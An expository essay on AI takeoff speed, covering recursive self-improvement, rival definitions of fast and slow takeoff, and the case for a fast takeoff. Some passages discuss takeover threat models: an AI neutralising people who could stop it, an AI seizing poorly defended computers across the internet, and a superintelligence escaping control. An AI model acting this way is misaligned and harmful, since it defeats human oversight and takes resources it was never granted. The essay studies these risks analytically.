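# Fast and Slow AI Takeoff, and Whether Acceleration Needs a Capability Threshold

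## How AI progress can speed up AI progress

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having limited influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. People have argued for decades about how long that period will last, and most of the argument is about one mechanism. Building AI is intellectual work, and AI systems can do a growing part of such work, so they can help build the next AI systems, which may then help more. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes AI development inside the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for a system that autonomously designs and develops its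 own successor. Ord's broader definition is more useful because it leaves open how much of the work AI must do before the process counts.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

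That is very compressed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. People build a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. The machine is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people could design.
3. The machine is itself something that people designed, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
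4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.
5. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines appears.

The "if" in the last step covers what Chalmers calls defeaters: a disaster, a lack of desire to continue, or someone actively preventing further progress. He also assumes that intelligence is a single thing we can measure and compare between systems, which not everyone accepts.

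The argument depends most on its fourth step, which assumes that greater intelligence keeps bringing greater skill at design, however far the sequence goes. Even if it does, machines could become "ever more intelligent" while their total gain stays limited. If the first new machine gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, each machine is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20. The argument also sets no limit on how long each generation takes to build, so it would hold whether each took a week or thirty years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" on related grounds, arguing that the explosion may not come if ideas get harder to find or if the loop runs short of something that better AI cannot supply.

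Good had been more careful a few years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described a plan to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He used "explosive" to mean only that development would be far faster than any previously seen in science. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably didn't.

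Both versions of the argument start with a very capable machine. The 1962 machine has the potential to be a Newton, and the 1965 machine by definition already surpasses people before it designs anything. Chalmers likewise starts the explosion proper with a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. So the argument is about what happens after AI has surpassed people, and it doesn't cover a world in which AI can do a third of a researcher's job, or most of it.

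### The loop as it runs today

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish. So GPT-6 is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but AI now does a great deal of the work of making AI.

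Writing code is the clearest example. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

AI also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as gains in real training runs, since they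 depend on how inefficient the original code was. But because both models did the same exercise, the comparison shows that the later one is much better at part of the work of making AI models.

AI systems have also begun to propose research methods, though this is less routine. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 per cent. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

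AI progress forms a feedback loop only if the improvements reach the systems that do the research, and sometimes they don't. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent speed up the training of Nanochat, his small chatbot. In a week, the agent cut the training time from just over two hours to one hour and 39 minutes. But the gain went to a chatbot about as capable as a model from 2019, and the agent itself got no better at research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve came closer to a loop. It found better ways to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of AI systems, which sped up the training of Gemini, Google's flagship model, by 1 per cent.

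Better AI can make research more productive, and more productive research can lead to better AI, forming a feedback loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that neither step is automatic. A model may improve at general tasks but not at the particular activity that is holding research back, and a laboratory may produce more research without producing a better model. The existence of the loop also doesn't determine how fast AI capabilities or research productivity grow with each cycle.

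AI research still depends on people for some steps. According to Anthropic, people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, judging which results to trust and seeing when an approach has hit a dead end. They also check AI's output, and this review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code rose. The leading companies intend to automate much more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's aims.

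### What goes into better AI

Researchers are only one of the inputs to AI progress. Another is computing power, or compute, which developers use in three ways. Training compute produces the model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs existing models, including those that do research. Developers also need data for the model to learn from, and algorithms, the methods that turn compute and data into a capable system.

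Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in algorithms as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed for a given capability falls. One simple measure is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that compute by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

The feedback loop is powerful because AI labour can replace human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this substitution by treating AI research as a long list of tasks, some of which only people can do. Better AI can take over more of these tasks, and it can do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it has already taken over. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain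 the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

More research labour should produce better algorithms sooner. How much sooner is unclear, because a million researchers will often have the same idea or have to wait for one another's results.

Compute is much harder to replace. AI can help to use the existing supply more efficiently. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a way of spreading work across Google's data centres that saved 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide. AI can also help to design better chips. But manufacturing chips and building data centres takes years, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost at once. This is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on advances in software. The AI systems that do research also need compute to run, and a chip running one of them is not available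 to train the next model, test an idea or serve a paying customer.

How much of its own training data AI can produce depends on the field. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate much of the data it needs by attempting problems and learning from which attempts succeed. In biology, the data may have to come from slow, expensive experiments. Some steps also take a long time. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more, and extra researchers, human or artificial, shorten it only if they find a more efficient way to train.

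### Three shapes of growth

How much the loop matters depends on how each round compares with the one before. Ord discusses a simple equation that many models of the process share:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, such as algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a positive constant. The exponent p sets how strongly the current level of A affects that speed. If p is 0, the level of A has no effect, so A rises by the same amount every year and growth is linear. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A rises by the same percentage every year and growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate rises with A and growth is super-exponential.

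The table gives an example of each shape, with every column starting from 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

In the linear column, the yearly growth rate falls from 100 per cent in the first year to 20 per cent in the fifth. It stays at 100 per cent in the exponential column and rises to 500 per cent in the last column. However, all three columns are equal after one year, and after two years rough measurements could easily miss the difference between 4 in the exponential column and 6 in the last. Growth can also be faster than in the last column. When p is greater than 1, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, while the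 numbers in the table always stay finite.

"AI is speeding up AI research" can mean that AI gives progress a one-off boost, raises its rate permanently, or makes its rate keep rising. Suppose that without AI's help, algorithmic efficiency would double every year and reach 32 times its starting level after five years. If AI discovers one training method that doubles efficiency once, progress continues at the old pace but a year ahead of schedule, and efficiency reaches 64 times its starting level in the same period. If AI instead makes efficiency quadruple every year, it reaches 1,024 times its starting level. Progress keeps accelerating only if the yearly multiplier itself keeps rising. If the multiplier goes from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16 to 32 over the five years, efficiency reaches 32,768 times its starting level.

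Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for every human day. From this measurement alone, we cannot tell whether the gain is one-off, lasting, or an early point on a steepening curve.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress is also hard to achieve. In the standard economic model of research, which Ord takes from the economist Charles Jones, ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a workforce of fixed size cannot sustain even exponential growth. If AI enlarges the research workforce only once, progress speeds up temporarily. The workforce has to keep growing to hold the rate steady, and to raise the rate it has to grow fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty. Better AI might provide that growth, since each improvement can add to the workforce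 that looks for the next one. How fast this loop runs depends on whether each improvement adds enough and how long each round takes.

A second question is where the analysis should begin. The Hindustan Times article dates the start of recursive self-improvement to when an AI system can create its successor with no human involvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives this a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028. The article follows Good in starting from a threshold, but its threshold requires AI to do only one job without people, rather than surpass them at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think AI has had feedback loops for a long time, and that researchers need to measure how strong those loops are. If they are right, one can study the speed of a takeoff without first naming a level of ability at which it starts.

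## What fast and slow takeoff mean

People who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow are often answering different questions. Some are asking how long AI will take to get from one level of ability to another. Others are asking whether the economy will speed up in stages, whether progress will come in jumps, or whether one project will get far ahead of the others. The same person can answer "fast" to one of these questions and "slow" to another without contradiction. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the widely used concepts he would like people in AI safety to rely on less, because he finds them very unclear. But most of the literature uses these terms, so it helps to know what each author is measuring and over what period.

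### Time on the clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures takeoff from when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to when it reaches strong superintelligence, which he defines as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in Barnett 2020, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes an intermediate point that Bostrom calls crossover, after which the system's improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than from work by others.

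Bostrom chose these lengths of time because they allow different responses. If a takeoff lasts decades, governments can react and developers can test each slightly more powerful system before building the next. Hardly anyone outside the project can do anything during a takeoff that lasts hours, so the outcome depends on what happens inside the project.

The end point is vague, however, because "contemporary humanity" could mean humanity as it was in 2014 or humanity at the time of the takeoff, with whatever AI tools it has by then. On the second reading, the end point rises as people become more capable.

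In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson also measures takeoff by elapsed time, but between different start and end points. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Assuming that AI reaches that end point by 2100, he gave a probability of about 10 per cent to a takeoff of under three months, 25 per cent to under a year, 50 per cent to under three years and 80 per cent to under ten years. He warned that these numbers were not robust.

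Davidson's takeoff therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson separately estimated the time from full automation to superintelligence, and his best guess was less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Someone can consistently expect Davidson's takeoff to last three years and Bostrom's to last six months, because the two periods are consecutive.

Davidson also distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which is about how quickly AI improves, from an impact takeoff, which is about how quickly its effects on the world grow. He and Bostrom both define takeoff speed by capabilities, while the main rival definition uses impact.

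### World output as the test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on economic growth in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If no four-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. World output is gross world product, the total value of what the world's economies produce. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 3 per cent that people in this debate treat as normal.

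Christiano's test is based on which of two periods of economic growth comes first, and doesn't mention any level of AI ability. Even his slow takeoff is extremely quick by ordinary standards, since the economy doubles in four years and later doubles in one. Barnett points out a third possibility, which he calls "no takeoff", where output never doubles within a single year. He notes that people could still eventually build superintelligent computers in that case.

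A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can also mean that AI affects the world earlier, because he expects weaker systems to transform the economy before the most powerful ones exist. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, the economy might already be growing at unheard-of rates in 2036 in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, even 2039 could look fairly ordinary.

But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, objected in a written debate about the post that the two sides don't share a fixed date for the arrival of superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In his view, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. The impact of a slow takeoff would then come early relative to superintelligence, but it may come late on the calendar. Christiano's claim that slow takeoff brings impact "sooner" therefore depends on both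 sides sharing the same end date.

The word "slow" also misleads people outside this debate. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that policymakers who hear it will confuse how smoothly AI progresses with how far away powerful AI is. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

### Jumps, and who gets ahead

"Smooth" and "sharp" describe the path that progress takes, with no set start or end. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as we would expect from extrapolating past progress. He builds on the researcher Katja Grace's method of measuring a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. If test scores have been rising by 5 points a year and one new system adds 50, that is a jump of ten years.

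The result depends on which period we extrapolate from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who projected the earlier trend would have badly underestimated progress. Some of Barnett's readers also preferred "gradual" to "continuous", because a mathematically continuous curve can still rise almost vertically.

Another disagreement is about locality, meaning whether one project pulls away from the world or many advance together. In Yudkowsky's classic scenario, which he calls "foom", a single AI quickly becomes too competent for the rest of the world to control. The economist Robin Hanson rejects this. He expects no project, or small set of projects, to outstrip everyone else, and he thinks of AI as an input to the whole economy, much like electricity. People often describe Hanson's view as "slow" for this reason, yet he has argued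 that machine intelligence could make the economy double every few months, which is faster growth than Christiano's test requires.

Some positions fall in between. The researcher Eric Drexler describes a range from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. Tobias Baumann would measure a soft takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world's economic activity rises, without having to say when AI reaches human level.

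"Hard" takeoff traditionally means foom, so it combines the claims that one system gets ahead, that it does so quickly, and that there is little warning. "Soft" can then mean anything that isn't hard, including both Hanson's rapid growth across the economy and Christiano's slow takeoff. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, uses the words more narrowly. A soft takeoff is a continuous build-up in which AI has already changed society and raised growth before it reaches general human ability, and a hard takeoff is an abrupt phase change. This narrow sense of "soft" comes close to Christiano's "slow", but a takeoff can be fast by his test even if thousands of companies are competing and capabilities never jump.

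### A worked example

These definitions differ even in a very simple economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years while having little effect on GDP until it was about to transform everything. Christiano replied with a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. We can fix human output at 1 and let AI output triple every year.

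Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is 1/81, or about 0.012, and the total is about 1.012. Over those four years the total grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

If AI output instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the first one-year doubling starts later, when AI output is 2 and the total is 3. Four years earlier, AI output was about 0.05. The total grows 2.85-fold over those four years, so the takeoff is slow.

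To apply Bostrom's measure of takeoff speed, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, we need to define both levels. Suppose AI reaches human level when its output equals human output, and superintelligence when its output is 1,000 times as large.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Christiano's test | Time on Bostrom's clock |
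|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 2.85-fold | Slow | 7.5 years (moderate) |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1.98-fold | Fast | 6.3 years (moderate) |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 1.12-fold | Fast | 3 years (moderate) |

AI output follows a steady exponential in every row, so all three takeoffs are continuous. The example also does not specify whether one company owns all the AI or a million companies do.

If human output stays fixed, Christiano's test classes a takeoff as fast when AI output grows more than about 2.97-fold a year. Small changes can move a case across that boundary. If AI output triples every year but human output grows by 3 per cent a year, total output rises 2.19-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff becomes slow. If AI output only doubles every year and human output stays fixed, total output never quite doubles in one year. That would count as "no takeoff",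 although AI output would pass 1,000 times human output within ten years of matching it.

In the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Almost all of that probability was on scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10 per cent to far more abrupt ones, so his view changed less than it might seem from the headline numbers. He also expects the real economy to favour a slow takeoff more than the example does, since people and AI working together should produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone.

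### The dispute over GDP

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. His *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that we should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could bring about both that point and faster growth, but the two might require different AI abilities and come after different delays. For example, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might still be worth using as a political faction's secret strategist. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market.

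He gives two scenarios in which the GDP test goes wrong. In one, companies need years to deploy new technology widely. Everyone is alarmed about AI well before the danger arrives, there have been smaller failures to learn from, and many projects are competing. People have the warning they hope for from a slow takeoff. But the economy goes from 3 per cent growth to 300 per cent with no period of 30 per cent growth in between, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test.

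In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises the people who might have stopped it. Because it is so expensive and has trouble getting more compute, output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as slow under the test, even though the point of no return came quickly.

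Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the first major point of no return. The takeoff is slower the more warning shots there are, the more AI systems differ from one another, the more aware people are of the risk, the more widely progress is spread across projects, and the stranger the world has already become. He admits that this definition has no precise criteria. That would make it hard to settle a bet with, and the main advantage of Christiano's test is that it can settle one.

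According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies would have time to deploy one generation before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his view. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, by contrast, the economy stays on trend until a superintelligent AI kills everyone, partly because regulation keeps weaker AI from having much economic effect.

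The two sides also disagree about a historical parallel. Kokotajlo pointed out that European powers already dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on his post argued that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14 per cent in the previous five centuries, and by the same figures the world's growth rate had doubled. Kokotajlo conceded that the industrial revolution supported his case less than he had thought, but still held that the decisive shift in power had come before 1700.

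GDP may also fail to register a technological leap. If half of everything we buy becomes 10 times cheaper to make and the other half stays the same, a basket of goods that used to cost $100 now costs $55, so the same resources buy about 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50 and the same resources buy almost 2 times as many. The thousandfold difference in technology hardly shows in GDP because the goods that did not improve now account for nearly all the cost.

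John Wentworth argues in *What do GDP growth curves really mean* that real GDP could stay smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians keep updating the prices they use, which shifts weight towards goods that technology hasn't revolutionised. A reader defended the practice as an ingenious way to compare productivity across eras, and far better than telling people that cheap computing has made them trillions of times richer than their grandparents. That is a fair defence of GDP as a measure of prosperity, but not as a measure of AI progress. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, likewise argues that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth.

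Christiano expects some measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how much they value AI research relative to other intellectual work. The GDP test is still useful for its original purpose of judging whether the economy will have changed dramatically before the most powerful systems arrive, but a "fast" result doesn't mean that AI itself made a jump.

### Precedents in economic history

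Christiano chose his four-to-one ratio so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in the historical record. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, checked whether the ratio meets that standard. The study used estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of them from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long the economy had taken to double and checked whether the economy had ever before completed a doubling in at most four times as long.

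On two occasions, world output apparently doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The second case is less certain because the records are so sparse, but at the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. The acceleration after 10,000 BC coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

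The industrial revolution is not on the list, so by this test it was a slow takeoff, while the arrival of farming was a fast one. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the lack of precedent, though he doubted the ancient figures and suspected that later revisions would make them less extreme. Even if the figures are right, they show economic growth speeding up over thousands of years. They give some reason not to dismiss a fast takeoff as unprecedented, but provide little evidence about whether AI could cause one within a decade.

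### Years of progress per calendar year

Ajeya Cotra has more recently restated the disagreement without GDP. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, each calendar year after that would bring.

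On the fast view, full automation of AI research sets off a feedback loop that produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology improves little during those months, because the gains are in software. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI develops technologies that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, the loop also accelerates, but only once machines have taken over the physical work of making AI, such as building its hardware. This takes longer, and some of the effects on the physical world appear before AI can fully replace scientists. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks from AI expect no takeoff at all, by which she means that automated science would speed up progress modestly, or just keep it from stagnating.

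The amount of speedup matters for anyone worried about a race between countries. If each calendar year brings 10 years of progress, a country with a six-month lead in AI could gain a five-year lead in weapons technology. If each year brings 400 years of progress, the same country could gain a 200-year lead.

Cotra's question starts from full automation of scientific thinking so that people can compare their expectations from the same point, but acceleration could begin earlier. She notes that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect that milestone to come later, with more acceleration before it. The fast view doesn't require a jump in AI's abilities either. On her account, they could grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029 while people outside the AI companies see a sudden change.

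Agreeing on a question like this would resolve some of the dispute, but probably not most of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

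## The case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made the best-known arguments for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would create a feedback loop unlike any in history. He also argued that general intelligence may do little until its last part is in place. Bostrom argued that far more effort will go into improving AI once it reaches human level, while the work is unlikely to get much harder. Whether each argument requires AI to pass a particular level of ability first is a separate question.

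### Feedback and the nuclear pile

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from his 2008 blog debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns a growing amount each year instead of the same amount. People already reinvest wealth and knowledge in this way, but they have not been able to redesign their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own algorithms.

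A program's ability to rewrite itself is not enough for a fast takeoff, though. *Recursion, Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, considers an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose it optimises its own code and becomes 20 per cent faster. It can then search for more improvements in the same time, which might raise the total gain to 24 per cent, and then to 24.8 per cent. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so the total never passes 25 per cent.

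The same post discusses EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", and it could rewrite any of its rules, including the ones it used for rewriting rules. EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller. But its changes to itself didn't lead to enough further changes, and it stopped improving even with Lenat's help.

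In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the example of the first nuclear reactor to illustrate what was missing. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The number of neutrons grows exponentially if this factor is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Adding bricks raises the factor, because a neutron has more chances to hit an atom before it leaves the pile.

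Fermi's pile reached a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its radioactivity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the total increase at around 16,000-fold. The radioactivity rose this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the factor had been 1.0006 without counting these delayed neutrons, the radioactivity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

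The uranium example is useful because it separates how much each round adds from how long a round takes, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would be like a pile that depends on delayed neutrons, whereas one that rewrote its own software or rented more computers could start the next round almost at once. Short rounds matter a great deal because gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the owner keeps reinvesting, far more than one that returns 100-fold at the end of the year.

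### What self-improvement has to deliver

Yudkowsky's fast takeoff depends on four premises:

1. An AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
2. It can make these gains with the computers it has, or with ones it can get quickly.
3. It can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn that advantage into great power over the physical world, starting from existing technology.

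His main evidence that the gains would keep coming is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as we might expect if each step had been much harder than the last. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so greater intelligence did not need exponentially more hardware. And brains grew as their algorithms improved. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, they should have shrunk, because the same thinking would have taken less energy.

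This is evidence about natural selection, which works by trying small random changes. Yudkowsky accepts that evolving a mind and engineering one almost certainly differ in difficulty. Human or AI researchers could run short of good ideas even though evolution didn't.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky also argued that a loop of this kind should either peter out or explode. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader objected that Yudkowsky's equation for reinvestment allows any rate of growth, so it doesn't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. Yudkowsky had already told another reader that the keyhole was the human timescale, because an AI could improve at an enormous range of speeds and most of them would look to us like either no progress or an explosion.

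Yudkowsky's point about speed is reasonable, but there is more room between progress stopping and exploding than he suggests. If p is one half in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, doubling A makes progress only 41 per cent faster. If A starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 100 per cent a year, it reaches 36 after ten years and 121 after twenty. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but progress never stops. Any value of p between 0 and 1 gives this kind of growth, so it doesn't require a narrow range of conditions. Yudkowsky therefore has to rely on his evidence that returns don't diminish much.

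The four premises require feedback strong enough to sustain itself, which depends on more than the AI's ability, so none of them strictly requires a capability threshold. A uranium pile can go critical when someone adds more of the same bricks. Yudkowsky thought an AI might similarly go critical when the same design gets far more computing power. He imagined an AI that ran on a thousand processors and needed fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. If it took over poorly defended computers across the internet, it might get 10,000 times as much computing power and improve ten times faster, finishing in five years.

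Yudkowsky also thought that a machine far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine could start the self-improvement loop. His median guess for the starting point was somewhere between an improved optimising compiler and an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann that ran faster and followed many lines of thought at once. He based this guess mostly on ignorance, as its wide range suggests.

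His prediction that the change will be sudden does rely on a capability threshold. He expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a self-improving mind stalls without outside help until it crosses a narrow border, then takes off. In 2008 he expected the real explosion to come once AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. So far, AI has gained this ability piece by piece. The Claude agents that worked on an open safety problem, for example, could design experiments but relied on people to choose the problem.

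The prediction is also about a mind working without outside help, whereas people and AI currently do AI research together. Yudkowsky considered feedback loops that include both people and computers in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, after a commenter said that chip engineers already use computers to design better computers. He asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down with only 1998 computers, and how much they would speed up with 2018 computers. He couldn't answer, but the same question applies to AI research at any level of AI ability.

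### The last gear

Even an AI that never modified its own code might improve abruptly if general intelligence hardly works until it is complete. Yudkowsky's evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, though only humans have landed on the Moon. In *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that this "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, as in a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

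The blogger Scott Alexander gives a fuller version of this argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase had fairly boring results, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The second was also fast, taking about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. If we scale the history of AI since 1955 to those 500 million years, going from chimpanzee to human takes about a year. Alexander admits that this comparison is forced.

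To get from here to a sudden takeoff, we need to believe three things:

1. A small change in the brain produced most of the difference between chimpanzees and people.
2. Evolution had already been pushing hard for general intelligence, so the jump reflects how intelligence works and not a change in what evolution favoured.
3. People building AI will run into the same jump.

Yudkowsky himself doubted that the change was small. Several million years is long enough for a lot of complex adaptation, so the difference could be the sum of many steps. Evolution also couldn't have left an essential part out of the brain and added it at the end, because animals had to survive with the brains they had in the meantime.

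Yudkowsky discusses the possibility that people pulled ahead mainly because of their numbers and because language let them build up knowledge over generations, rather than because of their individual brains. Learning to accumulate knowledge might be a gain that a species gets only once, in which case the human example wouldn't show that another improvement in brains would bring another leap. He replies that people may have only just crossed that threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, as AI systems could.

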